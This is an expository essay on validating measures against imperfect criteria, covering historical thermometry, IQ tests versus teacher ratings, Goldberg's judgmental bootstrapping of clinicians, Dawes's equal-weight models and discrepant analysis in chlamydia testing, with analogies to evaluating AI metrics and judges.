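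In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers that needed almost no theory. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test, because when an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354°C and one made of crystal read 360.5°C. Air thermometers agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C, even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities.

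This was a demanding test of reliability, because Regnault deliberately changed things that should make no difference. An AI metric can be tested in the same way, by rewording a chatbot's answer without changing its quality and checking whether the score changes. Although a failure is informative, consistent readings aren't necessarily true, since several types of thermometer could each pass and still disagree with one another. A thermometer filled with a different gas read about 3 degrees lower than Regnault's air thermometer near 320°C. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined absolute temperature around 1850, and physicists came to regard gas thermometers, including air thermometers, as only approximately right (Barwich and Chang, 2015, *Sensory Measurements*).

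Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from an imperfect standard, use it to learn more, and use what they have learned to correct it. He thinks a new standard should agree with the old one as far as is plausible, but may contradict it. NYU's notes illustrate this with a person who holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water. The water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. A thermoscope gives the same reading wherever it is placed in the water, and most people accept the reading because they don't believe the same water can be both warm and cool.

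Agreement among different instruments can also count as evidence. In the late eighteenth century the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. Other methods measured how long a hot object took to cool, how much ice it melted, or how much it warmed a bath of cold water. These methods agreed reasonably well with each other but not with Wedgwood's, and scientists abandoned his. Barwich and Chang say that there was no absolute right or wrong in this process. Still, the agreement was some evidence because the methods were so different. A flaw in timing how fast an object cools is unlikely to produce the same error as a flaw in weighing melted ice.

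Early thermometer readings agreed with touch, which gave scientists a reason to take the instrument seriously. They had reason to trust it over touch only once it revealed regularities that they could check by other means.

### The Binet scale and the teachers

Cronbach and Meehl's second example is the intelligence scale that Alfred Binet developed in France in the early twentieth century. Psychologists first valued it because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. Without that agreement, they would have discarded it, as they had discarded reaction time. By 1955 they trusted the test more than the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that if a child has an IQ of 135 and three teachers complain about how stupid the child is, psychologists keep the score unless someone made a mistake in giving the test. They then look for whatever else, such as personality or study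 skills, is holding back the child's schoolwork or distorting the teachers' judgement.

The passage gives several kinds of independent evidence for the thermometer but none for the intelligence test, so trusting the test over the teachers requires other evidence. Teachers and tests still agree only moderately. *Accuracy of teachers' judgments of students' cognitive abilities* (2016), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, reports an average correlation of 0.50 between teachers' judgements of intelligence and measured intelligence. Students' later outcomes might show which is more accurate.

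Fischbach, Baudson and colleagues (2013), in *Do teacher judgments of student intelligence predict life outcomes?*, made this comparison over 40 years. In 1968, teachers in Luxembourg rated the intelligence of their 12-year-old pupils on a five-point scale, and the pupils took a nine-part German intelligence test. The researchers analysed data on 731 of the pupils at age 52. The table gives the correlations between the measures taken at age 12 and the later outcomes.

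| Outcome at age 52 | Teacher's rating | IQ | School grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Occupational status | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Years of education | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Academic degree | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Income | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Functional health | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Self-rated health | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

A single teacher rating predicted most of these outcomes better than a nine-part test did. Judging by the sample size, only two differences are clearly larger than chance would explain: the teacher rating predicted occupational status better, and the test predicted adult IQ better.

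Neither outcome is a neutral comparison of the test and the teachers' ratings. The adult IQ score favours the test, because the adults retook the same test they had taken as children, and a knack for that kind of puzzle would raise both scores. Only about half of them agreed to retake it. Occupational status favours the teachers, because teachers influence grades and promotion, which affect how long a child stays in education and what jobs are open afterwards. The teachers' ratings correlated at 0.79 with school grades but at only 0.51 with IQ. After Fischbach and colleagues accounted for IQ, grades, family background and years of education, the remaining links between the ratings and later outcomes were small and not statistically significant.

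Fischbach and colleagues offer two explanations for the teachers' predictive power beyond IQ. A teacher's low opinion may have held a child back, or the teachers may have noticed real differences that the test missed. The data can't separate the two. Thermometers don't have this problem, because reading one doesn't affect whether the lead melts.

The study therefore gives little support for trusting the test over the teachers as a general rule. In 1968, the teachers' ratings were the better guide to which children would reach high-status jobs. The test might still be the better measure of reasoning ability, if the teachers were mostly rating schoolwork. To decide that, researchers would need a definition of intelligence that doesn't refer to the test. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, makes this point about IQ tests in general. Their scores can predict important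 outcomes even if nobody knows what they measure, but calling them measures of intelligence requires defining intelligence separately.

Such a definition can change with new evidence. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who finds that scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities rise and fall together, and concludes that intelligence is the "manipulation of words". The researcher has to revise this definition when a test that uses wooden blocks and mimed instructions turns out to measure the same thing. Spearman had already proposed in 1904 that performance on many different tests reflects a general factor, *g*. Barwich and Chang see nothing wrong with combining tests that agree, but call it "highly problematic" to treat *g* as *the* measure of intelligence.

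### The operationalist objection

Some psychologists thought that researchers shouldn't make such claims. Anne Anastasi wrote in 1950 that a test can be objectively validated only as a measure of a specific criterion, and called any claim that it measures more "pure speculation". Harold Bechtoldt wrote in 1951 that validating a test against a criterion means accepting some procedure as "an adequate definition of whatever is to be measured". If teachers' judgements define intelligence, the bootstraps effect is impossible, because the three teachers are right by definition and the IQ of 135 is an error.

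This view owes much to the physicist Percy Bridgman. He created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, and every existing gauge broke down, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant where nobody could yet measure it. In 1927 he answered that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it. Length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are therefore two concepts, which can share a name as long as the results match wherever both methods work. The same reasoning implies that a thermometer measures something different from what we feel by touch, so it doesn't correct the sense of touch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard this position as extreme and outmoded.

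Cronbach and Meehl replied that Bechtoldt's rule works only if researchers accept the criterion as adequate. Researchers who doubt it can check it against a better criterion, but then they need to check that one too, and so on without end. In reply to Anastasi, Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that the same article allowed psychologists to interpret a test by its relations to many other kinds of behaviour, none of which had to be the criterion. They also argued that drawing a conclusion from a pattern of correlations is ordinary scientific inference.

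Their example is an imaginary test of proneness to anxiety. It correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might therefore measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would mind failing more. But it also correlates at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt their thinking. It is almost unrelated to the students' career aims and social class. Anxiety explains this pattern much better than ambition does, and different results would have counted against it. Anastasi was right that one correlation with one criterion can't support such a claim, but several different correlations can.

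The operationalists' position makes sense when the criterion is the thing people care about, as when a city wants to know how safe its streets feel to residents. If the city wants to know where people get robbed, residents' feelings are only an imperfect sign of that.

### Explaining away the disagreements

Anastasi's warning still applies to people who trust a test too much, because they can always find a reason why the criterion was wrong. The teachers might be biased, or the child might be bored, lazy or shy. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that a developer who blames the theory for every conflict with the test is heading for "delusion", unless the research continues with a better theory. They required fresh data to test any new explanation, so someone who blames the teachers' bias in the case of the bright child should predict which other children those teachers will underrate, and then check.

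Psychologists often skip this work. *Why Conventional Practices in Construct Validation Provide Limited Evidence of Construct Validity* lists three common practices that weaken the evidence for a test, including revising the theory after seeing the results. Schimmack finds that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations. He asks for at least three independent methods of measuring the same construct, as many as the method of triads requires.

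Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, object to validating tests by correlations. They define a test as valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. On this view, even many of the expected correlations aren't enough, and researchers should study how the attribute produces the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because heat makes the mercury expand and physicists can explain how. Critics of intelligence tests question whether a single attribute causes the scores, and 40 years of correlations can't settle that.

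Cronbach and Meehl had recommended watching people take the test as one way to study the process. If students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores don't show that they are bad at mathematics, even if the scores predict their later grades well.

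## Models of clinicians that predict better than the clinicians

Binet's test agreed with teachers' judgements but contained none of their ratings. A metric built entirely from the labels it is meant to match can also predict better than they do. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, fitted a statistical model to the ratings of each of 29 clinicians, then compared both the clinicians and their models with hospital diagnoses. Most of the models were slightly more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, although Goldberg had used no diagnoses to build them. This method is called judgmental bootstrapping. Developers of AI metrics do something similar when they fit a metric to human labels, as AutoMetrics does with its regression.

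### 861 patients and 29 clinicians

Goldberg reanalysed data that Paul Meehl, co-author of the bootstraps passage, had collected in the 1950s on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire that produces a profile of 11 scores. Most of the scores measure how closely a patient's answers resemble those of people with a particular disorder, such as schizophrenia or depression. Hospital staff had diagnosed about half the patients as psychotic (out of touch with reality) and the rest as neurotic (emotionally disturbed but still in touch with reality).

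The 29 clinicians were 13 staff psychologists and 16 trainees (Ganzach, 1997, *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*). They saw only each patient's 11 scores and rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. They had to place most patients near the middle. They knew each patient had one of the two diagnoses, but not how many patients had each.

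Meehl had picked a task that should have been hard for a simple formula. MMPI specialists believed that the meaning of one score depended on the others, which would mean that a weighted sum of the scores left out a lot of information. He expected such a formula to be more accurate than trainees but less accurate than skilled clinicians. The staff psychologists and the trainees turned out to be about equally accurate, with ratings that correlated with the diagnoses at 0.285 and 0.281 on average, respectively.

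For each clinician, Goldberg ran a linear regression that predicted the clinician's ratings from the 11 scores. The regression gave each score a weight, and the resulting model rates a patient by multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results. Here the clinician's ratings are the criterion, the model is the metric, and the hospital diagnosis is the outcome used to compare them.

Goldberg expected a gain because a clinician "has his days". A tired or distracted clinician may rate the same profile differently from one week to the next, while a formula always gives it the same rating. But the formula also drops any sound rule the clinician uses that a weighted sum can't express, so it could easily have done worse than the clinician.

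### When the model wins

Goldberg worked out the condition from the lens model equation, which the psychologist Kenneth Hammond and two colleagues published in 1964. Put the diagnoses and one clinician's ratings on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Regression splits each of them into a weighted sum of the 11 scores and a leftover. Four correlations then describe the situation:

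- Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and their weighted sum, so it measures how well the best linear formula could predict the diagnoses from the test.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and their weighted sum, so it measures how closely a linear formula can reproduce the clinician.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the clinician weights the scores in the best possible way.
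- C is the correlation between the two leftovers. It is positive if the clinician picks up something about the diagnosis that a weighted sum misses, such as a score that matters only when another is high.

The weighted sums have standard deviations of Rₑ and Rₛ, and the leftovers have standard deviations of √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²). Regression also leaves each leftover uncorrelated with all 11 scores, and therefore with both weighted sums. The clinician's correlation with the diagnoses can then come from only two places, what the weighted sums have in common and what the leftovers have in common:

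clinician's validity = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

The model of the clinician is the weighted sum without the leftover. Its Rₛ is 1 and the second term vanishes:

model's validity = G × Rₑ

Subtracting one from the other gives Goldberg's condition:

model − clinician = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

The first term is the accuracy clinicians lose by departing from their own weighted sum, and the second is the accuracy they gain when those departures are right. The model predicts more accurately than the clinicians if the first term is larger.

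Across all 861 patients, the typical clinician had a G of 0.68, an Rₑ of 0.46, an Rₛ of 0.77 and a C of 0.08. The first term is 0.072 and the second is 0.046, so the model's correlation should be 0.026 higher than the clinician's. Goldberg measured average correlations of 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for their models, which agree with the equation after rounding.

With the other values fixed, the typical clinician would have needed a C of about 0.13 to match the model's accuracy. That threshold depends heavily on Rₛ. When a clinician's judgments closely follow a weighted sum, the model has little inconsistency to remove, so the clinician can beat it with even slight skill at spotting exceptions.

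### A small but regular gain

For 25 of the 29 clinicians, the model predicted the diagnoses better than the clinician did. The largest gain from using the model was 0.07, and the largest loss was 0.01. The most accurate clinician reached 0.39 and the most accurate model 0.43.

Goldberg also tested the models on patients they had not been fitted to. When he built them on half the patients and tested them on the other half, 86% still predicted better than the clinicians they modeled. When he built them on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still better, by 0.02 on average. In the clinic where the clinicians did best, all 29 models predicted better than the clinicians when he built them on all 200 patients, and 62% did when he built them on 33 patients, three for each weight.

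Goldberg reports a sign test with p < 0.001 for the finding that 25 of the 29 models predicted better than the clinicians they modeled. The test treats the 29 comparisons as independent, but the clinicians all rated the same patients and tended to rate them alike. The result is good evidence that the models predicted better for these patients, but much weaker evidence that they would do so for others.

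The typical model correlated with its own clinician at 0.77. The diagnoses show that the clinician's departures from the model made the ratings less accurate overall. Someone who validated the model against the clinician's ratings, as developers validate AI metrics against human labels, would have attributed the imperfect correlation to errors in the model.

Formulas fitted to the diagnoses themselves did even better. The best weights for the 11 scores reached 0.46, and a formula Goldberg published in 1965, which simply adds three of the scores and subtracts two others, reached 0.44. No clinician matched either formula. Goldberg therefore recommended judgmental bootstrapping only where outcomes are missing or too incomplete to fit a formula to. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who seldom learns what happened to the callers.

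### The average of the clinicians beat its own model

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians and fitted a model to the average. This time the model was worse. The average rating correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35 and its model at 0.33. The terms of the equation show what changed:

| | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Rₑ | 0.46 | 0.46 |
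| Rₛ | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy lost by departing from the weighted sum | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Accuracy gained by departing from it | 0.046 | 0.052 |
| Model minus clinician | +0.026 | −0.016 |

Averaging the clinicians' judgments had already cancelled much of the inconsistency, so the model had only half as much left to remove. Clinicians were sometimes right to depart from the weighted sum. Averaging preserved these departures because several clinicians made the same ones, but fitting a model removed them.

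This is probably the study's most useful result for anyone with several labels per case. Averaging removes random error and keeps any nonlinear insight the raters share, while a linear model removes both. By a rough calculation, the average of two clinicians would have been about as accurate as the typical model of one clinician.

Adding another hundred clinicians to the average would hardly have helped, though, because the 29 shared most of their error. If their errors had been independent, their average would have reached roughly 0.8, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. It reached only 0.35, which implies that any two clinicians correlated at between 0.6 and 0.7. They all read the same 11 scores, so a misleading profile would have misled all of them.

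Having 29 people rate every patient is also impractical, so Goldberg tried to identify the one clinician whose model would beat the group's average rating. He couldn't do this without the diagnoses. A clinician's consistency, Rₛ, had no relation to accuracy. Clinicians who agreed closely with the average had models about as good as the average, while those who agreed less had models that were either much better or much worse. Choosing a clinician who agreed with the average was therefore a safe way to avoid a bad one, but was unlikely to find the best one.

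### Diagnoses made with the test in hand

Random mistakes in the hospital diagnoses would lower every correlation by the same proportion and leave the ranking of clinicians and models unchanged. A more serious problem is that some of the hospital staff had seen patients' MMPI results before diagnosing them. Researchers call these patients' profiles "contaminated" (Ganzach, 1998, *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*). Of the 861 patients, 300 had uncontaminated profiles, 469 had contaminated ones, and for 92 nobody recorded which. Goldberg marked three of his seven samples as uncontaminated, and the sample sizes show which of the other four were contaminated and which were unrecorded.

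| Sample | Patients | Staff had the MMPI results | Typical clinician | Typical model | Average of all 29 | Model of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 77 | No | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 42 | No | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| E | 181 | No | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| C | 103 | Yes | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| F | 166 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| G | 200 | Yes | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
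| A | 92 | Unknown | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The typical model predicted better than the typical clinician in all three contaminated samples. In the uncontaminated samples, it predicted better in the two small ones and clearly worse in the large one. The averages, weighted by number of patients, were about 0.18 for the typical clinician and about 0.16 for the typical model in the uncontaminated samples, and about 0.31 and 0.36 in the contaminated samples.

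Contamination could have produced this pattern. If the staff read the test by roughly adding up the scores, their diagnoses would partly follow a weighted sum. A model that is also a weighted sum would then fit the diagnoses well and share some of their errors, which would favour it in the comparison. G, which measures how well the clinicians' weights matched the best weights for the diagnoses, was between 0.50 and 0.74 in the contaminated samples and between 0.24 and 0.38 in the others.

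The samples also came from different hospitals with different patients, so contamination isn't the only possible explanation. With 42 patients, the 0.10 gain in sample D could easily be chance. The loss in sample E is harder to attribute to chance, particularly for the average of the 29 clinicians, which beat its model by 0.107, or roughly three standard errors. Goldberg's equation is algebra, so it holds in every sample. But the claim that models of clinicians predict better than the clinicians is much less certain where the diagnosis was independent of the test, and other tasks are better for testing it.

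### Random weights and equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes, Goldberg's colleague at the Oregon Research Institute, had found the same effect in graduate admissions. In 1971 he explained it much as Goldberg did, saying that people follow valid principles poorly and the model extracts the principles. Dawes (1972) wrote "I was wrong" and withdrew this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*.

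Dawes asked a research assistant to build linear models with random weights. The assistant put the variables on a common scale, coded them so that higher values should go with higher outcomes, and gave each one a random positive weight. They built 10,000 models for each task and, to Dawes's great surprise, the models predicted about as well as models fitted to people's judgements. Models that gave every variable the same weight predicted even better.

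Dawes and Corrigan published the comparison in 1974. The figures below come from Dawes's 1979 summary in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Each figure is a correlation with the true outcome, and the first three columns are averages.

| Task | People | Models of the people | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
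| Students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights beat the models of the people in three tasks and fell short in two. Equal weights beat them in all five. On Goldberg's data, equal weights did better than all but five of the 29 clinicians and nearly as well as the average of all 29. (Dawes credits Goldberg with 26 winning models, but Goldberg's own table shows 25.)

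The average of thousands of random models gives every variable the same weight. An equal-weight model therefore has to predict better than the random models do on average, for the same reason that the average of several raters' scores is more accurate than a single rater's score.

The lens model equation helps explain why the exact weights matter so little. Any fixed set of weights has a validity of G × Rₑ, where G is the correlation between its scores and those of the best weights. Suppose a formula uses two uncorrelated variables and should give the first twice the weight of the second. Equal weights produce scores that correlate at 0.95 with the best ones, so they keep 95% of the achievable validity. Even reversed weights, which give the second variable twice the weight of the first, keep 80%. If the two variables correlate at 0.5 with each other, the reversed weights keep 93%. Decision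 theorists call this a flat maximum, because accuracy changes little as the weights move away from the best ones.

Using equal weights instead of the best ones loses more validity in some tasks than in others. Equal weights kept 87% to 100% of the achievable validity in the four other tasks but only 74% in Goldberg's. His five-score formula also used equal weights, apart from the plus and minus signs, and it kept 96%. Leaving out six of the scores helped far more than fine-tuning the weights would have. Dawes and Corrigan had concluded much the same in 1974, that people need to pick the right variables and then only need to add them up.

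Much of the gain from judgmental bootstrapping therefore seems to come from applying sensible variables consistently, and little from the expert's weights. People still choose the variables and decide whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and the random models depended on both choices. A developer who fits a metric to human labels can run the same check by giving its components equal weights. If the equal-weight version predicts outcomes just as well, the fitting has captured little of the raters' expertise beyond the list of components.

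The 0.19 for faculty ratings is less solid than some of the table's other figures. It comes from the admissions committee's scores for only 23 students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale. The committee had also admitted all 23, and a score usually predicts less well among people who were selected on it. The 0.19 therefore probably understates how well the committee judged applicants.

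The people who were supposed to use a formula did not always accept it, even when it predicted well. Dawes knew of one hospital, in Ann Arbor, that tried Goldberg's five-score formula and dropped it because it made obvious errors. The formula's validity was 0.44, so it did make many errors, but no clinician in the study did better.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

Dawes knew of one published failure of judgmental bootstrapping. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which of 60 companies would go bankrupt within three years. Half of the companies had gone bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the companies correctly (44.4 of 60), and the models of the officers classified 72% correctly (43.3 of 60). The difference was small but statistically significant, and 77% of the officers were more accurate than their models.

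Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios were highly skewed, with a few companies far from the rest. A weighted sum gives such a company an extreme score, even if the officer would sensibly treat it as merely very good or very bad. When he rescaled the ratios to remove the skew and refitted the models, 72% of them beat their officers. The officers' apparent advantage had come from interpreting extreme ratios sensibly, which the models could also do after the rescaling. However, Goldberg chose the rescaling after seeing Libby's result, so the reversal is weaker evidence than a planned test would have been.

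The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the companies correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers did better. Dawes pointed this out, but it is easier to pick the best ratio once the bankruptcies are known.

The clinicians' departures from a weighted sum also contained some information about the diagnoses. Goldberg had tested 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly used with the MMPI, and only one, about as many as expected by chance, helped predict what the linear formula missed. Ganzach instead first worked out which nonlinear patterns the 29 clinicians' ratings followed, then checked whether those patterns predicted the diagnoses.

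The patterns concerned scatter, meaning how much a patient's scores differ from each other. Two patients can have the same average on the scales linked to psychosis, one with two moderate scores and the other with one very high score and one low one. A sum that weights the scales equally gives both patients the same score, but the second is more likely to be psychotic, because one strong psychotic symptom was enough for the diagnosis. Similarly, scatter among the scales linked to neurosis was evidence of neurosis.

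Ganzach added the two kinds of scatter to Goldberg's five scores, fitted the formula to one set of patients and tested it on another. The formula's correlation with the diagnoses rose from 0.44 to 0.46, and from 0.41 to 0.45 when the two sets were swapped. Contamination doesn't seem to explain the gain, since scatter predicted at least as well among the 300 patients diagnosed without the test. Clinicians who relied more on scatter among the psychotic scales also tended to have more accurate residuals (r = 0.57).

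These improvements are small, but they qualify Dawes's conclusion. Linear models discard some of the clinicians' expertise, which was found only by studying their ratings. The clinicians' other nonlinear habits were less useful. Ganzach found that the staff psychologists gave extra weight to whichever of the 11 scores looked most pathological, more so than the trainees did, but were no more accurate. He couldn't show that this habit was mistaken either, because the test predicted so weakly that his analysis had less than a 10% chance of detecting a benefit.

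### Other tasks

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies that compared people with linear models of their judgements. It excluded studies in which people got feedback as they went along, since most professionals rarely do. Overall, the models predicted better than the people. The paper found no clear difference between experts and novices, or between fields such as medicine and education.

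Their list of studies in medicine, business, education and psychology contains 39 comparisons. The model predicted better in 28, worse in 10 and equally well in one, and the median gain was 0.04, close to Goldberg's 0.03. The list includes only the uncontaminated samples for Goldberg's clinicians, so the general finding doesn't depend on the contaminated diagnoses. Those samples had 77 and 181 patients, and the model had a gain of 0.02 in the first and a loss of 0.05 in the second.

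The two largest gains, 0.73 and 0.67, are hard to believe. They come from a study in which eight students predicted other students' scores on an attitude scale. In one version of the task, the students' predictions correlated with the scores at only 0.23, so a gain of 0.73 would mean that models of these poor predictions were almost perfect. Kaufmann and Wittmann also list an earlier reviewer's figure of 0.08 for this study.

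The models did better where the outcome was an objective fact, such as bankruptcy, than where it was a test score or another person's opinion. Shared error may partly explain this. When a model of one doctor's judgement is tested against another doctor's opinion, some of the quirks it removes may be ones both doctors share, and removing those lowers the agreement.

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) left C out of its analysis because earlier research had put the average C at only 0.08. A C that small still matters, because the gain from consistency that it offsets is also small. For Goldberg's typical clinician, C was also 0.08 and cancelled more than half of that gain.

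For a model of someone's judgements to predict well, those judgements must also be partly accurate. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, three pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded nine features of each biopsy and rated how severe the disease was. All the patients later died, and the severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long they lived. Models of the ratings were no better, with a difference of −0.01 in Kaufmann and Wittmann's list. The features the pathologists had coded did predict survival when Einhorn fitted a formula to the survival times instead of the ratings.

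## Chlamydia tests judged by a weaker test

Goldberg could compare clinicians with models of them because he had a hospital diagnosis for every patient, but laboratories that validated new chlamydia tests in the 1990s had no such outcome. The established test for this sexually transmitted infection was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria from a patient's swab. DNA-amplification tests, such as the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), instead copy the bacterium's DNA until there is enough to detect. These tests find infections that culture misses, but laboratories judged them against culture and so counted those detections as false positives.

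### Sensitivity and specificity

A test's *sensitivity* is the share of infected people who test positive, and its *specificity* is the share of uninfected people who test negative.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are infected. Culture detects 80 of them and gives no false positives. A new test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, so it detects 90 of the infected patients and gives false positives for 18 of the 900 uninfected ones. If the two tests miss infections independently, the new test detects 72 of the 80 infections that culture detected and 18 of the 20 that culture missed.

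Culture is negative for 920 patients, and the new test is positive for 36 of them. Measured against culture, its specificity is 884 / 920 = 96.1%. Half of the 36 apparent false positives are real infections. Even a perfect test would seem to have a specificity of only 97.8%, because the 20 infections that culture missed would count as false positives.

A bad test could produce the same disagreements. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) states that there is "no statistical solution" for telling which of the two tests is wrong.

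### Rechecking only the disagreements

Laboratories tried to solve the problem with *discrepant analysis*, also called discrepant resolution. They ran an additional test on the samples where the new test and culture disagreed, replaced culture's result with that additional test's result, and recalculated sensitivity and specificity. Some laboratories rechecked every disagreement, and others rechecked only the samples that were positive on the new test and negative in culture.

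In the example, a laboratory would recheck the 36 patients who are positive only on the new test. A perfect recheck would confirm the 18 real infections and reject the 18 false alarms. But the recheck sometimes used a similar assay, which might react to the same stray DNA. The table shows the results if such an assay confirms all 18 real infections and 12 of the 18 false alarms.

| | Truth | Against culture | After a perfect recheck | After a recheck by a similar assay |
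|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients counted as infected | 100 | 80 | 98 | 110 |
| Sensitivity of the new test | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Specificity of the new test | 98.0% | 96.1% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Share of its positive results counted as correct | 83.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 94.4% |

After the recheck by the similar assay, the new test's false alarm rate seems to be 0.7% instead of the true 2%, and the laboratory has recorded 12 healthy patients as infected. If the laboratory also rechecks the eight patients who are positive only in culture, and the similar assay misses six of those infections too, the new test's sensitivity seems to rise to 98.1%.

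*Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* compared a PCR test with a stain that uses fluorescent antibodies. After the researchers used other methods to recheck the samples on which the two tests disagreed, PCR's reported specificity rose from 88.6% to 93.6% and its sensitivity from 93.6% to 94.5%. They also reran the PCR on all the disputed samples and got the same results every time, but a PCR that reacts to the wrong DNA would probably give repeatable results too.

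Rechecking only the disagreements can never make the new test look worse than it did against culture, because a recheck can turn a disagreement into an agreement and nobody rechecks the results that already agree. The FDA's guidance points out that even a coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. In the example, a coin would confirm about 18 of the 36 disputed positives, and the new test would seem to have a sensitivity of 91.8% and a specificity of 98.0%. A perfect recheck gives the same figures, although the coin would be wrong half the time. The new test gains the most from a rechecker that makes the same errors, because that rechecker confirms nearly all of the new test's disputed results.

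An AI judge would benefit in the same way. In SciIntBench, a benchmark of requests for help with research misconduct, GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority on 77.7% of the responses to Covert requests. If researchers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to decide the other cases, the published agreement rates suggest it would have agreed with GPT-5.5 in roughly 85% of them. GPT-5.5's apparent agreement would have risen to about 97%, whether the two judges were right or made the same mistake.

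### The dispute over discrepant analysis

In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (*The Lancet*, 1996), Hadgu argued that laboratories should stop using the method to evaluate tests. Hadgu said that its estimates for PCR and another amplification method, the ligase chain reaction, were too high, and would be even with a perfect rechecker. In the table, two infected patients whom both tests missed still count as uninfected after a perfect recheck, so the new test's sensitivity seems to be 90 / 98 instead of 90 / 100.

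Schachter, Stamm and Quinn (1996) responded in the same journal that year, in *Discrepant analysis and screening for Chlamydia trachomatis*. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* defended discrepant analysis in more detail, comparing its bias with the bias from using culture alone. It concluded that discrepant analysis gave only a small bias in specificity, generally smaller than culture's. The sensitivity estimate was less reliable, because it depended critically on whether culture ever gave false positives.

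Both conclusions hold in the example. With a perfect recheck, the new test's measured specificity is 98.0%, which is almost exactly correct and much closer than the 96.1% measured against culture alone. But suppose culture is wrongly positive for five of the 900 uninfected patients, perhaps because of contamination, and the new test is negative for all five. A laboratory that rechecks only the new test's extra positives would still class those five patients as infected. The new test's sensitivity would then appear to be 90 / 103 = 87.4%, which is too low instead of too high.

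Hadgu replied with *Discrepant analysis* (1999), which used a typical published example to argue that sensitivity and specificity could be overestimated by enough to matter to patients. Hadgu also objected on principle to letting a new test help determine who is infected. Discrepant analysis does this because the choice of which patients to recheck depends on the new test's results.

The defenders had a good case that judging the new tests by culture alone was unfair. Even rechecking with a similar assay gives a specificity of 99.3%, which is slightly closer to the truth than the 96.1% from culture. But the error now makes the new test look better than it is, and the size of the error depends on how many mistakes the two assays share, which the laboratory doesn't know.

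The defenders were also right that the new tests were better than culture at finding infections. *Molecular Diagnosis of Sexually Transmitted Chlamydia trachomatis in the United States* describes culture's sensitivity as "greatly inferior" to that of amplification tests. Chlamydia testing is therefore a real case of a metric that was more accurate than the criterion used to judge it, even though discrepant analysis measured the difference poorly.

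### What the FDA recommends

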